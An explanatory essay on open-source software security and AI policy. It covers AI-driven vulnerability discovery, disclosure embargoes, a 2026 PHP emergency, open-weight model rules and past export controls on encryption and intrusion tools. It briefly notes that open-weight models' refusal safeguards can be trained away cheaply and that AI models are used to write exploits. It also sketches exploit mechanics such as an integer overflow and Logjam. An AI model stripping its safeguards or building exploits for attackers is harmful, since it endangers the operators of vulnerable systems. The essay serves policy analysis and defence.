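# Relying on open source while regulating it: software security and AI policy

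## Open-source code, open model weights and the policy conflict

Software is open source when anyone may read, use, change and redistribute its source code, the text that programmers write. Governments and companies run a great deal of open-source software, often inside products whose other code is secret. Open-weight AI models are similar in that their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. American officials currently count on open-source projects to help secure the country's computers, while some legislators want to limit open-weight models, especially Chinese ones.

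Both attitudes appeared in 2026. In July the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that takes in reports of software flaws, ranks them and passes repair information to defenders in government and industry. Its partners include open-source groups, and it mainly handles flaws that AI models discover, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* by the law firm Wiley. On 20 November the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China warned in a joint report that American firms had already built Chinese open-weight models into their operations. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

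In their July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen granted that firms choose Chinese models for sensible reasons, such as lower cost and less dependence on a handful of proprietary providers. *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the House Homeland Security Committee's announcement of the letter, also raised the concern that American "cyber defenders" might have to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. A government's own defenders may want the same models it would like to keep from attackers.

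### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a small open-source library reads picture files. Mistakes in such libraries are common. A hospital's patient portal, a bank's app and a tax office's upload form all contain this one, mostly because a larger component they use depends on it. Its maintainers, who review proposed changes and release new versions, are two volunteers working in their spare time.

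The library calculates how much memory a picture needs by multiplying the width and height given in the file. It stores the result in a 32-bit number, which cannot exceed 4,294,967,295. At one byte per pixel, a picture 65,536 pixels wide and 65,537 high needs 4,295,032,832 bytes, so the stored number passes its maximum, restarts from zero and ends up as 65,536. The library therefore reserves only 65,536 bytes, then copies in all the picture data in the file, overwriting whatever is next in memory.

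This is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something it should not. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw, here a picture file whose extra bytes make the server run the attacker's instructions. A vulnerability can go unnoticed for years before anyone writes an exploit for it. A vulnerability that attackers are already using when it becomes public is called a zero-day.

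If a researcher found the bad multiplication and published it at once, the hospital and its attackers would learn of it on the same day. The usual alternative is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The period of secrecy in between is called the embargo. The American cybersecurity agency CISA set out the practice in July 2026 with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* advises suppliers to answer a report within a set time, such as two or three business days, to let the researcher check the fix, and to look for other mistakes of the same class. The agencies concede in a footnote that expectations differ for open-source maintainers, and the two volunteers in this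 example have no product-security department.

If the volunteers never answer, the researcher can turn to an intermediary such as CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. The program collects and analyses reports, works with the supplier on a repair, gives users time to apply it where possible, and then publishes. If the supplier does not respond, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after its first attempt at contact, whether or not a patch exists. Deadlines like this prevent suppliers from suppressing reports, but sometimes reveal flaws that nobody has fixed.

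Keeping a flaw secret for longer is not always safer. CISA and its partners point out that attackers may find the same flaw independently, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. Open-source projects also tend to make their repairs in public, so anyone who notices the change to the picture library's multiplication in the project's history can see where to look for the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn such clues into working exploits, and that projects therefore have to patch and release faster.

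When the maintainers publish the fix, the flaw should also get a record in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability a standard identifier. The hospital, the bank and their suppliers can then tell that they are discussing the same bug. Some suppliers repair flaws without mentioning them. CISA and its partners advise against this, since users are far less likely to install an update if nobody has told them why it matters.

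A published fix may not protect anyone right away. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses what Nisimi calls backport gaps, where a project has corrected its main line of code but no released version contains the correction. After a release, distributors and product vendors have to put the new version into what they supply, and operators then have to install it. In the invented case, the maintainers might release on day 20 and the bank update on day 22, while the hospital waits for its portal vendor until day 60 and the tax office does not know that it has the library.

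On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, an open-source programming language behind roughly 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known, released updates for two critical vulnerabilities. In certain conditions, these could let an attacker without a login run code on a server. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency had funded a 2024 security audit, and follow-up work to that audit had already found early signs of the problem behind one of the vulnerabilities. A safe repair then required hard choices about compatibility and third-party extensions, and the PHP Foundation has acknowledged that scarce resources and weak decision-making also played a part. Jeff Borek and Mike Linksvayer describe the case in *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (Open Source Security Foundation, 2026) and stress that the danger persists wherever the affected version runs without an update or another effective protection.

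### Open weights and hosted models

A trained AI model consists mainly of weights, numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model responds to an input. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) calls a model open-weight when anyone can download its weights and freely modify them. The developer may still keep the training data and much of the code private, in which case outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The paper avoids the phrase "open-source AI" because it often overstates how much a developer has shared.

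Official documents use the term "open source" more loosely. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional advisory commission, describes Chinese laboratories that publish code and weights as taking an "open-source approach". Readers of policy documents have to check each time whether the writer means open-source code or open model weights.

A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, so the provider can watch for misuse, refuse a request or close an account. Developers of both hosted and open-weight models usually add safeguards (training and filters that make the model refuse harmful requests). With open weights, users can train the model to stop refusing. The House Homeland Security Committee says this costs a few thousand dollars of computing for a recent model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

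### Source code and weights compared

Anyone who reads the picture library's code can find the faulty multiplication and explain why it is wrong. Outsiders can probe an open-weight model's behaviour much more freely than a hosted model's, which helps research, but no single line in the weights corresponds to a mistake. *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source Software* (2024), by CISA's open-source specialists, adds that if a developer withholds the training data, users can do only a little to understand or reduce a model's vulnerabilities.

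Repairing a model also differs from repairing code. Correcting the library takes a few characters, and anybody can check the result. A developer can improve a model by training it further and publishing a new version, but the side effects are harder to foresee. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards during further training, and standard tests often missed the change. Who wants the repair probably matters more for policy. A hospital with a faulty library is itself in danger, so it has good reason to update, but somebody who downloaded a model to attack hospitals has no reason to install a version that refuses to help.

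Nobody can recall either code or weights. Old copies of the picture library will remain on forgotten servers for years. But each installed update reduces the harm the flawed version can do, whereas an old copy of a model keeps all its abilities whatever the developer publishes afterwards. Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* quotes the International AI Safety Report's statement that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Published exploit code falls between the two, because its author cannot withdraw it but it stops working on every system that has installed the repair.

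The maintainers of a library generally do not know who runs it, and few people expect them to. Developers of open-weight models know just as little about their users, which matters more when the model can carry out attacks. The House chairmen note that a firm can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Licence terms are a weak substitute for oversight. Özcan and colleagues mention the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade. A company that hosts a model can see much more of how it is used, but this can be a drawback for defenders. The Centre for Future Generations values open weights partly because European institutions could use them to analyse sensitive security data without sending it to a foreign company.

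Open-source code and open model weights also differ in what they cost to run. The picture library adds almost nothing to the bill for a computer that the hospital already owns. Weights may be free to download, but a large model needs specialised processors and engineers to keep it working. Among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times the size of others. A company with many requests may still save money by running a model itself instead of paying for a hosted service, which is one reason American firms adopted Chinese models. But a volunteer maintainer with a laptop might be unable to run a frontier-scale model, even if its weights are free.

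### What would count as helping collective defence

Collective defence means that when one party finds or fixes a flaw in shared software, everyone who uses the software can be protected. If someone corrects a flaw in a picture library, a hospital and a bank that install the update are both protected, though neither had to find the flaw. A tax office that uses the same library is not protected until it installs the update too.

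The most direct sign that a rule or tool helps would be a fall in the number of flaws attackers exploit, or in the damage they do with them. This is hard to measure because attackers hide, and their numbers change for reasons unrelated to the rule or tool. How quickly users install repairs is easier to observe. One could count the days from a private report until, say, nine in ten exposed systems run the corrected version. A third measure is which defenders can use capable tools, and on what terms, including volunteer maintainers and small hospitals as well as large banks. Wider access is valuable mainly as a way to speed up repairs and reduce exploitation. If a policy gives attackers the same access, exploitation could rise even as more defenders get the tools.

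The number of flaws an AI tool finds does not by itself show how much good it does. One tool might report 500 genuine flaws in a year to maintainers who have time to repair only 60. Another might report 100, each with a tested patch, and 80 of those patches might reach the systems at risk. If the flaws are equally serious, the second tool has done more good. Attackers could also exploit the 440 flaws left unrepaired from the first tool's reports if anyone leaked them. Counts of CVE records can also mislead. CISA and its partners want suppliers to publish records even for flaws they find internally, so a rising total may reflect greater openness more than worse software.

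Policymakers will rarely have clear evidence on these measures before they must decide. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the general problem an "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*, because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting can leave society vulnerable.

### Three objects of regulation

Debates about openness and security often conflate three things a law might apply to: open-source code, security research and its tools, and model weights.

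Rules on code concern how people write, publish and supply software. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, for instance, requires suppliers to maintain a policy for receiving vulnerability reports.

The law can punish security research even when the code is open. The researcher in the invented case was free to read the picture library, but she might have faced a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law, if she had tried her exploit on the hospital's live portal. This is why CISA and its partners recommend "safe harbor" wording, in which a supplier declares good-faith testing authorised and promises not to sue. Research tools raise a separate difficulty, since a program that checks for the flaw can also help someone exploit it. In 2024 CISA's specialists described a general consensus among security professionals that publishing such tools helps defenders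 more than it harms them, partly because adversaries often obtain the tools anyway. They expected the lesson to carry over to AI, but admitted that they could not foresee every use. Their argument rests on experience with software tools, and the differences between software and model weights in repair and monitoring are a reason for caution in applying it to weights.

Rules on weights can restrict who publishes, downloads or uses a model, and these restrictions have different effects. Smalley reports that the House chairmen recommend barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Such a ban could reduce American dependence on the models, but the files would stay online and attackers could still download them.

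A single attack can involve source code, security-testing software and model weights. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for penetration testing (probing systems for weaknesses) that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A rule on publishing source code or on who may possess testing software might have covered the tool. A rule on weights would have mattered only if the attacker ran the model on their own machines, since using a hosted service doesn't require downloading the weights.

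## How AI finds flaws in open-source code and who repairs them

AI models now find flaws in open-source software much faster than people repair them. According to the AI company Anthropic's public dashboard of its Claude models' findings (2026), by 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 suspected flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, who had patched 629 of the flaws. After a model finds a flaw, someone still has to check it, fix it and install the fix on the computers that run the software.

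### From public code to an installed repair

An AI search starts with a copy of the source code and a computer on which the model can build and run the program. The model works as an agent, choosing its own next steps. It reads files, looks for places where the program handles data from untrusted sources, and guesses what could go wrong there. In the picture library, it might find that the width and height come straight from the file and guess that their product could exceed 32 bits. Many guesses are wrong, often because the program already rejects the dangerous input elsewhere.

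Anyone may use AI to search open-source code for flaws. Anthropic searches closed products only where it has authorisation, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. This difference helps explain why so much AI flaw-finding has focused on open source.

To test a suspected flaw, the agent writes an input that should trigger it and runs the program on that input. Testers often use a build with a sanitizer, a set of extra checks that stop the program when it touches memory it shouldn't. A crash shows that something is wrong, though an attacker may not be able to do more than crash the program. A real flaw may not appear if the test machine differs from the ones people use. PHP's developers therefore keep test environments for every platform they support, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening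 PHP Security* (2026).

Someone then has to remove duplicates, because one mistake can cause crashes in several places and several researchers can find it independently. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the project's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). False reports take up time too. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, received five findings from Anthropic's Mythos model, of which three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

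The private report a maintainer receives usually includes a severity rating to help them decide what to repair first, but these ratings can mislead. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, compared the ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude put 91.5% of them in the two highest categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Reports can also arrive too late to be useful. Projects had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic told them.

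AI can also write patches. Google says its CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025 (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*). Someone who knows the project still has to judge whether a patch removes the flaw and whether it breaks something else.

Even a correct patch may never reach a release. At many projects, somebody has to copy each fix into the supported releases by hand, and small teams tend to neglect this or leave their automation unused. Roi Nisimi's scans have found thousands of these missing fixes, called backport gaps. Nisimi told Bressers that the maintainers who left them generally knew they were fixing a security flaw. Many of the changes cited the security advisory's number.

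Users then have to install the release. An application may contain dozens of open-source components, some of which contain others, so each developer in the chain may have to wait for the one before to publish a new version. Zorz describes this problem in an account of a paper for the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. According to the paper, most open-source applications also ship without a list of their components, so many operators, like the tax office in the earlier example, don't know what their software contains.

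### The AI Cyber Challenge and Gold Eagle

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, set up the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether software could find and repair flaws largely without people. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs. Each team's system had to find them, show that they were real and write patches that kept the program working. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. The teams agreed to publish their systems as open source.

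The organisers could score the competition because they had planted the flaws and knew what was there to find. But the competition left out some of the hardest parts of real repair, such as getting overworked volunteers to accept patches and hospitals to install them.

Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the White House announced on 14 July 2026, handles exchanges between those who find software flaws and those who repair them. An executive order makes the Treasury Secretary, the National Cyber Director, the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, and the heads of the National Security Agency and CISA responsible for it. They are to coordinate software scanning, confirm the flaws it finds, and set priorities for repairs and the distribution of patches, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026). The Treasury houses the clearinghouse, which was already operating when officials announced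 it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

Open-source maintainers, AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure can all send findings into the same pipeline. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, participation is voluntary, and the government had not named the companies involved at launch. A single pipeline could spare maintainers many duplicate reports, which were Torvalds's main complaint. But it would also hold information about many unrepaired flaws in one place, so a leak could do serious damage.

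The White House promised to receive and patch vulnerabilities "at a speed and scale never seen before". Outsiders could test this promise if the government published how many repairs reached users and how long each took. A clearinghouse's effect on repairs depends on whether the partners also contribute people who can write and review patches, because it does not create maintainers itself.

### Reading Anthropic's numbers

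Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the whole process. It released the first on 22 May 2026 in an update on Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected defenders early access to Mythos. The next day, Coopersmith (2026) sent the reporting and patching figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. In June, the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) repeated them alongside the total number of findings.

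| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share of reported flaws doubled, from 6% to 12%. Over the same period the number reported but not patched tripled.

Maintainers have repaired 629 flaws, which is fewer than 2% of the 37,966 candidates Claude found. That percentage is not the share of real flaws repaired, because a candidate is any distinct crash or suspicion that nobody has yet checked, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2%. The rate may be lower among the rest, since Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious. The confirmed total also includes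 duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers cannot normally reach the faulty code.

The outside firms had checked 1,862 of the 5,087 reports. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. These unchecked reports may include false alarms. Anthropic and the firms had not yet reported a number of confirmed flaws because they lacked the capacity.

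Patches lag behind reports, so a flaw reported on 1 November had almost no chance of being repaired by the next day. The figure for patched flaws also doesn't show how many users have installed the fixes. Comparisons between months need care too, because Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates.

Human review suggests that fewer of Anthropic's findings are serious than the company first estimated. In May it estimated that 6,202 of its 23,019 findings were of high or critical severity. Reviewers judged 90.6% of the findings they examined to be valid but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. If the 62.4% rate held for all 6,202, nearly 3,900 would be high or critical.

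In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic partly answers this by publishing a hash for each finding, which is a short fingerprint computed from the finding's text. When Anthropic later releases the text, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has altered the finding. A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw was serious or that the overall totals are right.

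Garrity found that after an update in late August, the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the detailed ledger showed 202. The ledger also had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones, which led Garrity to doubt Anthropic's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were genuine. This second point is weaker because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and issues a new fingerprint.

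GitHub, which hosts a large share of open-source projects, and Microsoft tried filtering AI findings much more heavily before contacting anyone. Their pilot, Codename MDASH, turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked, private reports for six projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. That averages 16 or 17 reports per project, which a small team could plausibly get through. Skilled people still have to check the findings, but the companies employ them, so volunteers don't have to do that work.

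### Too few people to make the repairs

In January 2026, Stenberg stopped paying people to report flaws in curl because of a flood of poor AI-generated reports. A few months later the reports had improved, but there were too many of them. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation dates this change to the spring, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders access to stronger models. Stenberg now values the tools, but the rate of reports to curl doubled in a year, according to the Atlantic Council. The team behind OpenSSL, which much of the internet uses for encryption, told Poireault that its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to roughly 70.

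PHP's security team consists of a few volunteers and paid contractors. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a team member has to read each report and try to reproduce the flaw before giving a verdict. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, which is at least six such reports for every vulnerability published.

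Companies further along the chain have also fallen behind. In May 2026 GitHub published 1,560 reviewed security advisories and was making more than 6,000 decisions on advisories a month, but incoming reports still exceeded its capacity, according to Saini (2026), in *Security and Vendor response*. Banks have told the software-security company Chainguard that they can use frontier models to find flaws they are not equipped to fix.

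Anthropic agrees that the shortage is of people to check, report and repair flaws. In a passage from its May update quoted by longform.social, it said some maintainers had asked it to slow its reports so that they had time to design patches. Anthropic also gave reasons in the update why the number of patched flaws looked low, including that its standard 90-day disclosure period had not yet ended.

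More money would help, but open-source income is unevenly spread. In 2024 the Linux Foundation took in about $292 million, while the Apache Software Foundation, which depends on volunteers and sponsors, took in about $2.4 million. Most users pay nothing. Quintin (2026) argues in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that companies should contribute both money and people.

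In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI to help maintainers sort and repair the flaws being reported. Two security programmes, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, manage the money. Part of it went to the PHP Foundation (2026), which set up an additional security team in May. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have committed $5 billion, 400 times as much as the grants, to Lightwell, a subscription service that supplies repaired versions of open-source packages to large companies. Red Hat says it will offer the repairs to the original projects, but each project's own staff still have to review them.

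### Why embargoes protect users for less time

If attackers need two weeks to turn a published patch into an exploit, a hospital that updates within ten days is fairly safe. If they need only six hours, the same hospital is exposed for most of those ten days.

AI has brought the time needed to exploit a disclosed flaw down towards hours. In June, Anthropic's security team reported that Mythos had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the core of Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each, according to the Atlantic Council. InfoQ reported Anil Madhavapeddy's warning that agents can exploit clues in public code. The warning applies especially to the unreleased fixes that Nisimi collects, because users cannot yet install them.

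When many people search the same code with similar models, they are more likely to find the same flaws independently. CISA and its partners count such independent discovery among the risks of a long embargo. VulnCheck expects outside researchers to independently find many of the flaws in Anthropic's queue, and worries that attackers will exploit some before Anthropic reports them. Both risks grow as the queue gets longer.

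Several companies have responded by sharing repairs privately before releasing them to the public. In June 2026 Chainguard launched Athena, whose members submit undisclosed flaws and receive patched software before the flaws become public. Three weeks later Chainguard said it had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities. Saini accepts that the reasoning behind such schemes "is not obviously wrong", since a public patch can help attackers within hours. But paying members get protection first, for software that everybody uses. Judging this trade-off requires knowing how long the public waits after members receive a fix, and what share of findings lead to a repair in the original project. According to Saini, no vendor publishes either figure.

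### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP's developers fixed two critical vulnerabilities on 21 October. One involved the cap that PHP sets on the memory each web request can use. If a request reached the cap while PHP was preparing some internal data, PHP could later use the unfinished data as if it were complete, which corrupted memory. On Apache web servers that run PHP as a built-in module, an attacker without a login could trigger this before any of the website's own code ran. The other vulnerability occurred when a fatal error left PHP pointing to memory from an earlier request.

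After the 2024 audit, developers had suspected that attackers could use the memory-limit problem, but they found no way to do so. Besides the compatibility problems, some proposed repairs would have created new ways to overload a server. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so work on the repair stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

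In 2026 researchers using AI developed the missing exploit. On 30 July the security firm Calif began auditing PHP through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for finding and repairing open-source flaws. On 11 August a Calif researcher, who according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* had used the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol, reported an attack that let an outsider run code on a server. OpenAI's researchers reported the same underlying mistake that day, and on 24 August the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it.

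The foundation had scanned PHP with Mythos earlier in the year, but it says the August reports made the full danger clear. Its security staff then made the repair their top priority. A working exploit ended two years of doubt about whether the repair was urgent. The foundation also says that several people could not have worked on the problem full time without its funding.

The flaws stayed secret for ten weeks. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, two days before the planned release of the fix, their catalogue numbers began circulating online. Calif had also mistakenly published a video of its exploit at work, and copies kept spreading after Calif deleted it. This sped up other people's attempts to write exploits, according to the foundation's statement, summarised by Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. PHP's developers brought the release forward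 by a day but could not publish at once because they were still packaging the fix.

Chainguard had received the patch in advance so that its customers could update as soon as the flaws became public. Early on 21 October it published software containing the fix, while most PHP users were still waiting for it. The foundation accused Chainguard of breaking the embargo and giving attackers a chance to study the fix. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment. Its early access may have increased the risk for other PHP users.

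Rijo (2026) reports in *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code* that the patch was released publicly at 13:30 UTC, less than 23 hours after the leak began. The National Security Agency urged operators to take unpatched servers offline, and governments and companies took down hundreds of websites. Krebs (2026) reports in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many sites, had begun filtering out attacks at 03:02 UTC. This gave its customers some protection more than ten hours before they could install the patch.

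Early accounts differ on how far the attackers got. Krebs wrote on the day of the release that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security company watchTowr also saw attempts, using tools written with AI's help, but that its head of threat intelligence said none had yet succeeded. The PHP Foundation had found no working exploit among those circulating the evening before. Attackers were probably trying in earnest but mostly failing when the patch came out. The threat feed OffSeq (2026) later listed confirmed break-ins, including some on Palo Alto Networks devices, though it is a weaker source than the people who handled the incident. By 30 October, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, judged that defenders had largely averted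 a wave of mass website hacks.

Many servers may remain exposed. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive regular updates. Not all of these systems are vulnerable, but Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of those that are might never receive a patch. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that on 19 November PHP's developers released fixes for seven more critical vulnerabilities, one of which existed because an October repair had been incomplete.

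### Open source as a testing ground

Critics say AI laboratories use open-source projects to show off their models and leave maintainers with the work. The Atlantic Council urges the laboratories not to turn open source into "de facto testbeds" or use the flaws they find as leverage to win business customers. It also wants them to publish more about their experiments, such as the kinds of flaws the models find and how maintainers respond, without exposing unrepaired code. By June, Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 of the 1,611 entries in its ledger.

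The laboratories can cite the grants, the checking they pay for and patches. Anthropic has engaged six outside firms to reproduce findings and write reports. OpenAI's Patch the Planet pays researchers to work on a finding until a repair is accepted. More than 30 projects have joined, including curl and Python, and an early five-day effort produced dozens of accepted fixes. Saini calls it the only part of OpenAI's security offering that gives maintainers themselves new capability, but notes that it is small compared with the commercial services. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that, after the PHP emergency, OpenAI also proposed a five-stage plan for handling flaws found by AI, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

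These efforts answer part of the criticism. In the PHP case, a laboratory helped with the research and coordination and helped prepare defences, and the flaw was fixed after two years of delay. Most projects on Anthropic's list have had less help. Over 60% of Anthropic's reports reached maintainers without an independent check, and 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch in November. Slowing down, as some maintainers have asked, would give them time to fix the flaws they already know about. But the flaws would remain in the code, where anyone with a capable model could find them.

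## What earlier controls on security code did to defenders

Repairing a flaw like PHP's depends on researchers privately sending exploits and patches to maintainers, who may live in another country. Governments have restricted this kind of exchange before, and each time the rules affected people who were trying to protect computers. The United States limited exports of encryption in the 1990s, a 2013 international agreement put hacking tools under export licences, and since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws to the state within 48 hours.

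### Encryption controls in the 1990s

In the early 1990s the United States classed encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence. Officials feared that strong encryption would hide the messages of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers from American intelligence. When the Commerce Department took over the licensing of civilian encryption in 1996, its rules treated posting a program on the internet as an export if foreigners could download it. The rules exempted printed source code but covered the same text on a floppy disk.

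Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. He had noticed that the government controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which compute the kind of fingerprint that Anthropic now publishes for its findings. He designed Snuffle to turn a hash function into an encryption system, to show that the distinction was absurd. According to the Ninth Circuit's appeal opinion in his case, *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the State Department told him he needed a licence for the program, a plain-English version of it and his academic paper. It dropped the requirement for the paper after he sued.

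The rules affected defenders by restricting research like Bernstein's and the products that companies sold abroad. Among the other researchers who gave sworn statements in his case, one said he had censored his own work for fear of breaking the rules, and another had faced a criminal investigation for publishing encryption software online. Their statements show that the rules deterred some people, but not how much research the rules prevented.

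The effect on products took longer to appear. Early versions of SSL and TLS, the protocols that protect web traffic, included deliberately weak "export-grade" options to comply with the export rules. Sophos' *Anatomy of a Logjam* (2015) explains that regulators thought companies could safely sell such software to potential enemies because those enemies' traffic would always be crackable.

One option weakened Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret while others listen. Suppose a browser and a server start from the public numbers 23 and 5. The browser picks a secret exponent, 6, and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The server picks 15 and sends 19. Each raises the number it received to its own exponent, divides by 23 and gets the remainder 2, their shared secret. An eavesdropper who has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19 must work out one of the exponents.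 With 23 this takes a few guesses, but with a large enough prime number it is impractical. The export rules capped the prime at 512 bits, or about 155 digits.

In 2015 researchers broke connections that used 512-bit primes. After a week of computation on one prime, they needed about 70 seconds to find the secret exponent for any connection that used it (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*). Doing this computation for two primes was enough to cover 92% of the popular sites that still offered the weak option.

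Modern browsers never chose export-grade encryption, so the researchers had to trick them into accepting it. In their attack, called Logjam, an attacker between the browser and the server changes the browser's request to ask for the weak option. The server sends back its 512-bit prime with a signature, but the signature does not cover which option the server chose, so the attacker can relabel the reply as normal encryption and the browser accepts it. Of the 539,000 popular secure websites that the researchers scanned in March 2015, 8.4% still supported the weak option. That same month, an attack called FREAK exploited a similar weak option left over in RSA, another encryption method (Bassill, 2015).

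The export rules were one cause of the vulnerability, because the protocol's designers added the 512-bit option to comply with them. The designers also left a gap in the signature, and administrators kept the 512-bit option so that old software could still connect. Adrian and colleagues showed that the attack worked but did not measure how often criminals used it.

The United States had abandoned the restrictions long before. In May 1999 two of the three judges in Bernstein's case held that the licensing scheme violated the First Amendment because officials had almost unlimited discretion, an application referred to the President could wait indefinitely, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. Later that year the court withdrew the opinion to let a larger panel rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. In January 2000 the government greatly relaxed the rules, as lecture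 slides by the cryptographer Tinani recount. People could then post encryption source code publicly without waiting for a licence, provided they told the government where to find it. However, some servers still had the weak options 15 years later.

### The 2013 control on intrusion software

The Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software to spy on dissidents. In response, Britain and France negotiated an addition to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export licensing. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) explains that in 2013 the members agreed to control the products that create, deliver or operate "intrusion software", and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. They defined intrusion software as software that is designed to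 avoid detection or defeat protections, and that either extracts data or makes a program run instructions from outside.

An ordinary proof that a flaw is real can fit this definition. The malicious picture file in the earlier example makes a server run instructions from outside, and it may also have to get past the server's protections. Notes on how to build the file could then count as technology for developing intrusion software. If the researcher emails those notes from Boston to one of the library's volunteers in Berlin, that is an export.

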